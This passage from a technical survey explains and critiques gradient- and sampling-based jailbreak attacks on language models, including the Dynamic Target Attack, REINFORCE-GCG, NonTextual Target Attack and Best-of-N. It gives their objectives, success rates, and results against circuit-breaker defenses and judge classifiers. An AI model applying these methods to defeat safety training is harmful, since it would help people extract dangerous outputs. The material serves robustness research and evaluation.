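The attack picks the partial answer because it has the highest score. Without the penalty, its loss is −ln(0.05)/4, or 0.75. If ten steps raise the opening's probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.40. Partial answers are now more common, and the next 30 samples may include a fuller one with a score of 0.85, which becomes the new target. A fixed opening with a probability of 0.00005 would have started at a loss of 2.48 and needed a 4,000-fold increase to reach 0.20, compared with a fourfold increase for the partial answer.

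### Why a probable target is easier to reach

Xiu and colleagues argue that a reply sampled from the model starts out much more probable than a fixed one, so it needs less optimization. In their example, the fixed reply had a log-probability of −52.63 under the starting prompt, and a sampled harmful reply had −36.68, which made it about eight million times as probable. A few steps then raised the sampled reply's log-probability to −28.03, while thousands of steps raised the fixed reply's to only −39.07. However, each extra token lowers a reply's total log-probability, so the comparison is fair only for replies of similar length.

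Sampling at temperature 2.0 reduces this advantage. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 at temperature 1 and its only alternative has 0.99. The rarer token's probability is about 0.09 at temperature 2.0, which the attack uses to pick its targets, but only about 0.001 at temperature 0.7, which it uses to test the prompt. A reply that is easy to find at the higher temperature may therefore be hard to produce at the lower one.

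Xiu and colleagues' experiments on how often to renew the target test the argument better. They split a total of 200 steps on Llama 3 8B among different numbers of targets. A single sampled target, used for all 200 steps, succeeded on 34% of AdvBench requests. COLD-Attack, an earlier search with a similar optimizer and a fixed target, succeeded on 43%, although it took 2,000 steps. Starting from a more probable target was therefore not enough for a high success rate. Success rose to 85% with ten targets for 20 steps each, 92% with 20 targets for ten steps each, and 100% with a new target at every step.

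Choosing among many replies mattered much less than renewing the target often, which seems to account for most of the gain. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests when the judge chose from 30 sampled replies per round, and on 90% when only one was sampled. Lowering the sampling temperature from 2.0 to 0.1 reduced success only from 94% to 88%.

Some successes may reflect repeated testing. If each of 200 test replies had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful about 87% of the time. But the run with a single target had as many tests and reached only 34%, so repeated testing alone can't explain the difference. The runs did differ in how much sampling they needed, since 200 rounds can take 6,000 sampled replies and one round takes 30.

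### Results against other attacks

Xiu and colleagues tested five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma. They used 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from a set they call HarmBench, although their link leads to JailbreakBench, a different test set. GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded, and the table shows success rates averaged over the five models. The times are for 100 requests.

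| Attack | AdvBench | "HarmBench" | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Target Attack | 89.2% | 82.4% | 200 | 3.7 |
| AdvPrefix | 89.4% | 63.8% | 1,000 | 23.7 |
| Random search with a template | 94.2% | 67.8% | 10,000 | 8.5 |
| COLD-Attack | 56.0% | 42.4% | 2,000 | 10.2 |
| GCG | 45.2% | 34.4% | 1,000 | 53.6 |

The Dynamic Target Attack was the fastest and had a clear lead on the second set. On AdvBench, Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search did better under this judge, and AdvPrefix did equally well. GCG was also at a disadvantage because Xiu and colleagues gave it a batch size of 16, so it evaluated only about a sixteenth as many prompts per request as in Zou and colleagues' tests.

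When the target model's gradients are unavailable, the attack still samples target replies from that model but optimizes the suffix on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 70% of requests to Kimi K2, a large open-weight model. AdvPrefix suffixes transferred from the small model succeeded on 59% and 72%, respectively. TAP scored 11% and 36%, but Xiu and colleagues had it develop its prompts against Llama 3 8B instead of the target model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it performs as designed.

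The prompts are sensitive to rewording. On Llama 3 8B, success fell from 98% to 46% when GPT-4 paraphrased each prompt before the model received it. The SmoothLLM defense, which inserted random characters into the prompt, reduced success only to 89%.

### Optimizing a judge's score directly

*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses no target text. It searches for a suffix that maximizes S(y), the probability, according to a judge, that the model's reply y is unsafe. This objective is close to expected harm, but it scores one reply at a time instead of averaging over the output distribution.

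The difficulty is that the judge reads finished text. Once the model has picked its tokens, no gradient leads from the judge's score back to the prompt. Huang and colleagues get around this by splitting each round into two problems:

1. Represent the current reply as a table of raw scores z, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the judge's vocabulary. Use gradients to change z so that it lowers −log S(z) + λ(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the changed reply and the current one. Stop when the changed reply reads as unsafe to the judge.
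2. Convert the change into the target model's vocabulary and add it to the scores of the model's current reply. Then adjust the suffix to reduce the mean squared error between the scores the model produces and these changed scores.

The conversion is needed because the two models may split the same word into different tokens. The attack then collects a new reply and repeats both steps. Each round still has a target, a table of token scores shaped by the judge's gradient, but the model need not have produced a harmful reply first.

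Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in sequence also solves the original one. They treat prompts and replies as continuous and assume that the first step finds the highest-scoring reply that an allowed prompt can produce. The result then follows almost immediately, because a prompt that produces that reply is by definition the best prompt.

The algorithm keeps the changed reply similar to the current one but does not ensure that any allowed suffix can produce it. Suppose the allowed suffixes can produce only two replies, which score 0.1 and 0.6. The first step might create a reply that scores 0.95 but is closer to the one that scores 0.1. Matching it would then lead to the worse suffix. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

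The experiments covered five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a 20-token suffix and 100 iterations. On AdvBench, the average success rate was 97.2% when scored with GPTFuzzer, a small classifier that also guided the search, and 96.4% when scored with the HarmBench classifier. On the HarmBench dataset, both rates were about 91%.

The main comparison also limits the other attacks to 100 iterations, far below their usual budgets. GCG, again with a batch size of 16, evaluated only about 1,600 prompts per request. By the HarmBench classifier, AdvPrefix succeeded on 17% of AdvBench requests for Llama 3 8B under this limit and on 74% with its default settings. The NonTextual Target Attack still did better, at 97%, but the limit accounted for most of the 80-point gap. The amount of computation per iteration also differs between attacks, since each iteration of the NonTextual Target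 Attack contains an inner loop that edits the reply.

Transfer was much weaker. Suffixes optimized on a small model and tried once on a larger one succeeded on 35% of requests for Llama 3 70B, 26% to 29% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 20% for Grok-3. The Dynamic Target Attack's 85% on Llama 3 70B is not directly comparable, because that attack drew its targets from the larger model. The test conditions also differed, and AdvPrefix's success rate when transferred to Llama 3 70B was 59% in Xiu and colleagues' test but at most 17% in this one.

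### When every sampled reply is a refusal

A search that draws its targets from the model's own replies depends on the model producing a useful target. Angell and colleagues' samples suggest that a harmful reply to a plain request can be very rare. If its probability is one in ten thousand, the chance of finding one in 30 samples is only 0.3%. Over twenty rounds of 30 samples, the chance would be about 6% if the suffix did not change that probability.

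Xiu and colleagues answer that the first target doesn't have to be very harmful. If the best of 30 replies is slightly less guarded than the rest, moving towards it may produce even less guarded replies in the next round. High temperature also makes unusual replies more common. But this works only if the replies differ in a useful way. The January 2026 algorithm always targets the highest-scoring reply. If that reply is a refusal with a score of 0.03, the algorithm spends ten steps making the refusal more probable. The later version sets a minimum harm score and samples more widely when no reply reaches it. Wider sampling helps find a target, but the target may be improbable at normal temperatures, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

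AdvPrefix avoids the shortage by taking candidates from uncensored models. If these models still refuse, it prefills their replies with words such as "Here". The openings may be less natural for the target model, so AdvPrefix also checks their probability. The NonTextual Target Attack can start from a refusal, because the judge's gradient indicates which changes would make the reply less safe. However, the attack's similarity term also pulls the changed reply back towards that refusal.

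Refusals may have been unusually rare in the white-box tests of both Xiu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Chat models normally receive requests with markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and developers train refusal in that format. Both papers' printed code for open models passes the prompt straight to the tokenizer without adding these markers. Unless the prompt already contained them, the model would have treated the request as text to continue and would probably have refused less often. Some of the published replies begin mid-sentence, which fits this explanation. Xiu and colleagues' code for black-box models does use the chat format, so this problem is less likely to have affected those results.

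### How the scorer's errors affect the target

If the judge misses a harmful reply, the attack loses one candidate and may find another in the next round. But if the judge overrates a harmless reply, that reply can become the target, and the next steps make it more probable. Taking the highest of many scores makes this more likely. If all 30 replies are harmless and the judge badly overrates 2% of harmless replies, there is a 45% chance that it badly overrates at least one. The same judge decides when the Dynamic Target Attack stops, so the search can end with a prompt that only appears to work.

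GPTFuzzer, which was used to pick the targets in Xiu and colleagues' main tests, can make such errors because it takes only the reply as input and can't check whether it answers the request. Many of the published targets sampled at temperatures of 3.0 and above are garbled, although the replies they led to were often more readable. On Qwen2.5, the attack's AdvBench success rate was 81% when scored by GPTFuzzer and 59% when scored by GPT-4.

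Changing the judge that picks the targets shows the effect more directly. When Xiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to pick targets in attacks on Llama 3 8B, the success rate measured by Llama Guard 3 rose from 94% to 100%, but the rate measured by GPTFuzzer fell from 92% to 44%. The attack had overfit to the judge that picked its targets.

AdvPrefix averages the verdicts on 25 continuations, which reduces the effect of isolated errors, though a consistent bias would remain. The NonTextual Target Attack follows the judge's gradient, so it could be especially prone to exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found little sign of this when they guided the search with four different judges, as success on Llama 3 8B stayed between 95% and 98% when measured by GPTFuzzer and the HarmBench classifier. But when three large models not used in the search judged the replies from the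 standard attack, the success rate was 82% with GPT-4o, 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PAIR, the best of the other attacks on average, scored 78%, 45% and 35% with the same judges.

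## The REINFORCE attack on expected harm

AdvPrefix and the Dynamic Target Attack find better target texts, but they still measure progress by the probability of a text. Geisler and colleagues measure it by expected harm. They use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992, to estimate how a change to the prompt would alter expected harm. The resulting loss function can replace the fixed target in an existing search, and they tested it in GCG and PGD.

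### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning deals with systems that take actions in a series of states and receive rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the average total reward from following the policy from that state onwards.

A language model generating a reply fits the reinforcement learning framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model's next-token probabilities are the policy. The only reward comes at the end, when a judge gives the complete reply y a harm score h(y). The prompt is the initial state, so its value is the expected harm E[h(y)].

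Reinforcement learning normally changes the model's weights to get a better policy. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for an initial state with a higher value. The same mathematics applies, because the probability of a reply depends on the prompt as well as on the weights. If the judge's score for a given reply does not depend on the suffix, the gradient of expected harm with respect to the prompt is

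∇E[h(y)] = Σ h(y) ∇P(y|x), summed over all replies y.

Geisler and colleagues meet this condition by showing the judge the original request without the suffix. The sum has far too many terms to compute, but the identity ∇P(y|x) = P(y|x) ∇log P(y|x) turns it into an average over the model's own replies:

∇E[h(y)] = Σ P(y|x) h(y) ∇log P(y|x) = E[h(y) ∇log P(y|x)].

An attacker can estimate this average by sampling a few replies, computing the gradient of each reply's log-probability and multiplying it by the reply's score.

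Suppose a model gives a harmful reply, scored 1, with probability 0.10 and otherwise gives a refusal, scored 0. If a small change to the prompt raised the harmful reply's probability to 0.11, its log-probability would rise by about 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. Multiplying this rise by the reply's score and original probability gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.01, the increase in expected harm. A rarer reply is sampled less often, but the same increase in its probability raises its log-probability more, and the two effects cancel.

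This formula uses the judge's score only as a number. Unlike the NonTextual Target Attack, the REINFORCE attack therefore needs the target model's gradients but not the judge's, and it can use any scorer. If the score measured factual errors instead of harm, the same method would search for prompts that make a model state falsehoods.

### The leave-one-out baseline

An estimate from a handful of replies is noisy. Harm scores are also never negative, so the plain formula would make every sampled reply with a score above zero more probable, including a near-refusal that scores 0.1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from each score. This does not bias the estimate, because the average of b ∇log P(y|x) is

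b Σ P(y|x) ∇log P(y|x) = b ∇Σ P(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The argument requires that b does not depend on the reply from whose score the attacker subtracts it. A leave-one-out baseline satisfies this for independent samples by using the average score of the other replies. With K replies, the weight of reply i is

wᵢ = h(yᵢ) − [sum of the other scores] / (K − 1),

and the attack minimizes

L(x) = −Σ wᵢ log P(yᵢ|x).

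For four replies with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2, the first weight is 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.80.

| Reply | Harm score | Weight | Weight with an added constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

A step that lowers this loss tends to make reply A more probable and the other three less probable, with the strongest push away from C. Each reply's weight depends on the other replies in the sample. Without reply A, reply D would be the best of the three, and its weight would be 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. As the model's replies become more harmful, the attack starts to push away from replies it previously favored.

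Each term −log P(yᵢ|x) is the cross-entropy loss that GCG already computes for its target. The new loss is therefore a weighted sum of GCG losses for several texts, some with negative weights.

The leave-one-out weights have a drawback when all the replies get the same score, because every weight is then zero and the loss gives no direction. This is common at the start of an attack, when every reply is a refusal, and again near the end, when every reply is harmful. Geisler and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the baseline as if there were one more reply with a score of 0.1. With four replies, the formula becomes

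wᵢ = h(yᵢ) − [0.1 + sum of the other scores] / 4.

If all four replies score 0, each weight is −0.025, and the attack makes the replies less probable. If all four score 1, each weight is 1 − 3.1/4 = 0.225, and the attack makes the replies more probable. The last column of the table shows that the constant changes the weights only slightly when the scores differ.

### Four replies per step

The loss for a fixed affirmative target, −log P(r|x), is a special case of this loss in which the only reply is the target r, its score is 1 and the baseline is zero. It is a biased estimate of expected harm because the reply is not sampled from the model. A target with a probability of 0.00001 would appear about once in 100,000 samples, but a search with a fixed target uses it at every step.

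Sampling honestly has its own problem, since a model with refusal training may produce no harmful reply for thousands of samples. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep some of the bias and use up to four replies at each step:

- The seed is a text that the attacker supplies, normally the usual affirmative opening. The model extends it to 128 tokens by greedy decoding.
- The random reply is one sample at temperature 0.7, with each token drawn from the 256 most probable.
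- The greedy reply stands in for the model's typical behavior.
- The harmful reply comes from memory. Once some reply has scored above 0.2, the attack keeps the most harmful one found so far. Above 0.75, it prefers replies that are longer or more probable.

The attack gives the seed's opening a score of at least 0.5, whatever the judge's verdict. The first step has three replies, including the seed. If the other two are refusals that score 0, the weights with the constant are about 0.47 for the seed and −0.20 for each refusal. The search therefore begins much like GCG, but also pushes the model away from its current refusals.

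The seed can become less important as the attack proceeds. In an attack on Llama 3 8B that Geisler and colleagues followed for 50 steps, the random reply first turned harmful at step 7, and the attack stored it as a target. At step 17, the greedy reply turned harmful too, and random replies then became more harmful on average. The seed's probability rose during the early steps but fell again after step 17, as the search moved towards the model's own replies, and it never had to become very high.

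### Scores for unfinished replies

Geisler and colleagues turn the verdict of HarmBench's yes-or-no judge into a number by comparing the probability of "yes" with that of the most likely other answer:

h(y) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(other)].

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of 0.67. The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the judge's most probable answer. In practice, almost all scores were close to 0 or 1, so they gave little indication of which of two refusals was closer to compliance.

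For finer detail, the GCG-based attack also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. It adjusts whichever of these lengths is closest to the length of the seed's opening so that the two match. HarmBench's judge often gives a short partial reply a score of zero even if the reply later becomes harmful, so the attack gives the partial reply the highest score that the reply reaches as it gets longer.

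Two further rules assign weights to individual tokens. When two replies begin identically, the shared tokens receive the higher of the two scores. Otherwise, if one reply turned into a refusal after 12 shared tokens and the other into a harmful answer, the refusal's negative weight would count against the opening of the harmful answer. The second rule gives the first token five times the weight of the 128th, with a steady decline in between, because early tokens largely determine how a reply continues.

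### The new loss in GCG and PGD

In REINFORCE-GCG, the version built on GCG, each step has four parts:

1. Generate replies to the current prompt and score them.
2. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss.
3. Use the gradient to shortlist tokens, and draw 512 single-token swaps as GCG does.
4. Compute the weighted loss of all 512 prompts, and adopt the prompt with the lowest.

Generating and judging new replies to all 512 prompts would take a great deal of compute, so part 4 reuses the replies and weights from part 1 and recomputes only how probable each prompt makes those replies. If a swap would trigger an entirely different harmful answer, its score therefore doesn't reflect that. The attack could find that answer only if it adopted the swap for some other reason and then generated replies to the new prompt.

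Part 4 also leaves out the random reply, partly to avoid optimizing for a text that the model may rarely produce. Once the greedy reply is harmful, the search accepts a swap only if the greedy reply stays harmful. At the end, it returns the prompt that scored best on a measure that heavily penalizes harmless greedy replies.

REINFORCE-PGD applies the same loss to PGD's blends of tokens. PGD derives a real prompt from each blend, and REINFORCE-PGD generates replies to that prompt, then computes the gradient with respect to the blend. It uses a smaller HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B, to save memory.

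Generating replies slows both attacks. On one H100 graphics processor, a GCG step on Llama 3 took 1.3 seconds. A REINFORCE-GCG step took 2.6 seconds when the replies were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Running 500 steps therefore takes about 11 minutes for GCG and between 22 and 110 minutes for REINFORCE-GCG. Comparing the 512 prompts accounts for 8.9 of the 13.2 seconds. PGD slows down more because it generates new replies at every step but produces only one new prompt from them. On average, changing the loss made a PGD step take 33 times as long and a GCG step nine times as long.

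Geisler and colleagues tested whether GCG would catch up with more time by running it for 5,000 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests. On Llama 3 8B, the two attacks with the new loss still had higher success rates at most running times, although this comparison used the judge that had guided each attack.

### Results on HarmBench

The main experiments covered 200 HarmBench behaviors, the self-contained text requests. Each attack had one trial per request, and HarmBench's Llama 2 13B judge scored one greedy reply to the final prompt. Geisler and colleagues call the result ASR@512, where 512 is the reply length in tokens, not the number of samples. The attacks used only the first 128 tokens.

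| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, new loss | PGD, fixed target | PGD, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the paper published at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Geisler and colleagues repeat the claim that the new loss doubled the success rate on Llama 3.

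Averaged over the five models, success rose from 55% to 80% with GCG and from 54% to 70% with PGD. The researchers kept the other settings of the original attacks and did not tune them for each model. On Llama 2 7B, PGD succeeded on ten more requests out of 200, which could be chance. PGD seldom succeeds on that model with either loss, so it may rarely find a first harmful reply to build on.

The GCG and PGD columns are less comparable with each other because GCG changed a 20-token suffix, while PGD changed 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it.

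A fixed opening can miss harmful behavior. In a random selection of successful replies, for example, the model sometimes refused in its first sentences and then answered the request anyway.

### Circuit breakers

The new loss made a larger relative difference on a model defended with circuit breakers, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Refusal training teaches a model to start with a refusal, but the model can still write the harmful answer once an attack gets past that start. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the harmful answer as the model writes it.

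As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors of numbers called representations. The defense trains a copy of the model to produce different representations from the original when it processes harmful text. One part of the training loss is

max(0, cos(original representation, new representation)),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A new vector of (4, 3) in place of an original (3, 4) gives a loss of 0.96, while (4, −3) gives a loss of 0. The training therefore turns the representations of harmful text until they have nothing in common with the originals. A model in this state usually can't continue the harmful answer and tends to produce incoherent text.

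A second part of the loss keeps representations close to the originals on ordinary conversations and on refusals. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with the two parts weighted equally. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from many of the harmful examples, leaving only the answers, so that the model would learn to stop even after it had begun to comply.

In its developers' tests on Llama 3 8B, the defense cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, with almost no loss on standard measures of ability. The prefilling result suggests that a fixed target does so badly here because the model would seldom go on to give a harmful answer even if the search made the affirmative opening certain.

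Earlier results had suggested that this defense was weaker than it looked. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated an attack that sets the model's input vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to real tokens. The original evaluation had reported a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3 8B. A different optimizer and a more meaningful starting text raised it to 51.7%, and judging 20 replies per request during the attack raised it to 100%. An attacker who can only send text can't carry out this attack, so these results don't show that a prompt would work.

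Geisler and colleagues provided evidence for real prompts. They tried other seeds, including openings from AdvPrefix and the most harmful replies from their successful attacks on the undefended Llama 3 8B.

| Target or seed | Defense | GCG, fixed target | REINFORCE-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual opening | None | 35% | 73% |
| AdvPrefix opening | None | 70% | 81% |
| Usual opening | Circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |
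| AdvPrefix opening | Circuit breakers | 14% | 48% |
| Earlier successful reply | Circuit breakers | – | 50% (selected requests) |

The paper's abstract reports that the success rate on the defended model rose from 2% to 50%. The 2% is for all 200 requests, but the 50% is only for those on which the attack had already broken the undefended model. Those were 73% of the requests, so half of them is about 37% of the full set. With the usual opening, the success rate on the full set rose from 2% to 23%.

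The fairest test of the new loss on the defended model uses AdvPrefix, because both attacks could use the same openings on the same requests. There, the new loss raised success from 14% to 48%. Without the defense, the choice of opening mattered about as much as the loss. Ordinary GCG with AdvPrefix openings reached 70%, and REINFORCE-GCG with the usual opening reached 73%. Finding the AdvPrefix openings took about five minutes per request on two H100 processors, so on an undefended model AdvPrefix may achieve most of the gain with less compute.

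The success rates against circuit breakers may overstate the attack's effectiveness. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies. Since HarmBench's judge accepts clear attempts, a reply that deteriorates halfway through can still count as a success.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Geisler and colleagues added the four kinds of reply one at a time on Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates for replies of 128 and 512 tokens.

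| Replies used | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target only | 29% | 35% |
| + random reply | 22% | 36% |
| + extension of the seed to 128 tokens | 24% | 34% |
| + most likely harmful reply so far | 42% | 56% |
| + greedy reply | 66% | 73% |

A random reply did not help by itself. Early in the attack it is usually a refusal, so it mostly steers the search away from refusals. The first large gain came from saving a harmful reply for reuse, which gives the search a target the model produced itself, as in the Dynamic Target Attack. Adding the greedy reply raised success by another 17 percentage points on the longer replies. The test also scores a greedy reply, so this addition directly targets what the test measures.

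GCG uses a loss both to propose swaps and to choose among the 512 resulting prompts. In another experiment, Geisler and colleagues separated these uses by combining three ways of proposing swaps (at random, with the gradient of the fixed-target loss, and with the gradient of the new loss) with two ways of choosing among the prompts (by the fixed-target loss and by the new loss).

The new loss helped most when the attack used it to choose among proposed swaps. Even random swaps then beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, and swaps proposed using the fixed target's gradient did surprisingly well. Proposing swaps with the new loss's gradient also seemed to help when the attack used the fixed target to make the final choice, but less. Random proposals were the worst of the three under either selection rule, so the gradients carried some information. Geisler and colleagues suggest that with 512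 varied swaps to choose from, a good choice can make up for poor proposals. The result also fits Li and colleagues' finding that the gradient ranks the tokens on GCG's shortlist poorly.

The weighted score is thus more important than the policy gradient from which the method takes its name. An attacker can compute the score without gradients if the interface returns the probability of a chosen reply, so random search or a genetic algorithm such as AutoDAN could also use it.

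*ECHO* (2026) provides separate evidence that the choice of score matters. It compared four scores for candidate prompts on Llama 2 7B, using 100 requests and the same search procedure and budget for each score. The scores were a random number, a count of words from the request that appeared in the reply, the log-probability of an affirmative opening, and a rating of the full reply's harmfulness. Only the harmfulness rating gave a strong enough signal to lead the search to usable jailbreaks. However, that score was the paper's own proposal, and it differs from REINFORCE-GCG's weighted loss.

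### How closely the attack follows expected harm

The derivation holds for replies drawn at random from the model, but only one of the four replies is a random draw. The other three are the seed, which the attacker supplies, the greedy reply, which involves no chance, and the harmful reply, which may come from a much earlier prompt. REINFORCE-GCG leaves out the random reply when it chooses among the 512 candidates, so this step, the most important part of the attack, ranks prompts by at most three selected replies.

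Geisler and colleagues could have corrected much of this bias by weighting each reply by how often the model would produce it, but they found that the simpler version worked well. The correction would also have removed much of the benefit, because a seed with a probability of 0.00001 would have had almost no influence. The search would again have had little to guide it while every sampled reply was a refusal.

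The loss also takes the logarithm of a reply's probability, so raising a harmful reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss as much as an increase from 0.1 to 1, although the second change adds 100 times as much expected harm. This helps early in the search, when harmful replies are rare, but a lower loss does not guarantee higher expected harm. Geisler and colleagues call their objective asymptotically consistent but acknowledge that the loss they compute is not strictly so, because its weights change as the replies change. They found that it still tracked an attack's progress well.

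The judge is a second source of error. REINFORCE-GCG used the same Llama 2 13B judge to guide the search and to measure success, so any harmless reply that the judge overrated could both steer the search and count as a success. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random selection of replies. But at least one counted success looks doubtful, because in the lines they print, a reply to a request about illegal downloads advises the reader to choose legal content.

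The PGD experiments are a better check, because the Mistral 7B judge guided the search and the Llama 2 13B judge measured the final results. With 128-token replies, REINFORCE-PGD's success rate across the five models averaged 13 percentage points higher under the guiding judge than under the other judge. On Gemma 1.1 2B, for instance, it was 96% under the guiding judge and 70% under the other. For PGD with a fixed target, which did not optimize any judge's score, the average difference was only 3 points. REINFORCE-PGD evidently exploited some of the guiding judge's errors.

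Most of the improvement remained with a second judge that had not guided the search. The 16-point average gain with PGD on 512-token replies was measured with this judge. The exception was Llama 3 8B. With the second judge, the new loss had a lower success rate than the fixed target at 128 tokens (48% against 55%) but a higher one at 512 tokens (69% against 57%). Both judges come from HarmBench and may share some errors, so a judge from another source would have been a stronger test.

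Scoring one greedy reply is also an odd way to test an attack on expected harm, because that reply can differ from most of the sampled ones. The published success rates therefore do not measure how much expected harm rose. Beyer and colleagues later sampled many replies and found that REINFORCE-GCG, like GCG, mainly made refusals rarer without making the remaining replies much more harmful. They could not explain why a loss based on harm had this effect. The nearly binary score may be part of the reason, since making a reply more harmful barely raises its score if the score is already close to 1.

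## Sampling-aware attacks under a fixed budget

An attacker who has found a promising prompt can sample 50 or 500 replies to it and keep the most harmful one. Beyer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured when drawing more samples helps the attacker more than continuing to search for a better prompt.

### Steps, samples and a budget

In their framework, an attack has T search steps and a list n = (n₁, n₂, …) with one sample count per step. At step t, the attacker draws nₜ replies to the current prompt, and the search then proposes the next prompt. The result of the attack is the highest harm score among all the replies. The attacker chooses T and n to make that score as high as possible while keeping

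Σ (cost of step t + nₜ × cost of one reply) ≤ B,

where B is the budget. Beyer and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter and token, and the backward pass that produces gradients takes another 4.

Standard GCG has the list (0, 0, …, 0, 1), because it generates only one reply, after the last step. That reply takes less than 0.01% of the attack's budget. PAIR and Best-of-N jailbreaking both have the list (1, 1, …, 1), but Best-of-N's prompts do not depend on earlier replies, so it samples without searching.

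### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) altered requests at random by scrambling letters, changing capitalization and replacing characters. They drew one reply to each variation at temperature 1 and stopped at the first harmful reply or after 10,000 variations. The attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, the rate was 41% after 100 variations and 0.6% when they sent each request once, unaltered. The researchers checked flagged replies by hand, but counted incomplete answers with relevant information as successes.

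Varying the request made Best-of-N more effective than resampling the unaltered request. On the three models compared, it succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often after 500 attempts. It also worked at temperature 0, where nearly all the randomness comes from the prompt, although this setting reduced success on text requests by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts drew a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. Suppose 1% of a request's variations have a 30% chance of drawing a harmful reply and the rest have none. An attacker who draws 100 replies to one random variation succeeds about 1% of the time, because that variation is probably useless. An attacker who draws one reply to each of 100 random variations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%.

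For a fixed number of replies, sampling one reply per variation does at least as well on average as sampling several. Sampling several can still be better if another reply to the same prompt uses less of the budget than a new variation. Biroli (2026) modeled this case in *Escaping Alignment* by assuming that even the best variation of a request has a limited chance of drawing a harmful reply. If that limit is 0.1, the first ten or so replies to a variation are nearly as useful as ten new variations, and later ones add less. For four chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the fitted limits imply about 2 to 15 replies per variation. Most of these tests added noise to the model's input vectors instead of altering the text. Biroli also disputes the power law that Hughes and colleagues used to predict success with more attempts.

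### Three sampling schedules

Trying every possible list n would be impractical, so Beyer and colleagues compared three simple rules for placing N samples:

- Optimize-then-sample puts all N after the last step.
- Uniform sampling spreads them evenly over all steps.
- Block sampling spreads them over the last few steps.

The best rule depends on how the search changes the prompt. Suppose an attack has four steps and eight samples. In one case, the chance that a single reply is harmful rises from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. In another, it rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and 0.20, then falls back to 0.02 because the last step spoils the prompt.

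| Schedule | Samples at each step | Success if the prompt keeps improving | Success if the last step spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize-then-sample | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 83% | 15% |
| Uniform | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 55% | 47% |
| Block of two steps | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 73% | 62% |

If the chance were the same at every step, the three schedules would do equally well. In the experiments, they differed little at equal budgets, and all did far better than one greedy reply.

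### Experiments and costs

Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench prompts: GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, a search designed to finish in about a minute on one GPU. They targeted four open-weight models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two of them, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, had ordinary safety training. The others were a Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers and a Llama 2 7B trained for "deep alignment", which teaches a model to go back to refusing after it has begun to comply.

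The researchers ran each attack in its usual form and saved the prompt from every step. They then sampled many replies to each saved prompt at temperature 0.7, which let them calculate afterwards how any schedule would have performed. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT and counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

The table shows how many 256-token replies could be generated with the computation used in one search step. The other columns give the ASR with one sample and with 50.

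| Attack | Cost of a step, in replies | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deep alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | 1% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | 1% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| GCG | 92 | 25% → 73% | 32% → 65% | 3% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | 4% → 13% | 12% → 54% |
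| PAIR | 35 | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 12% |

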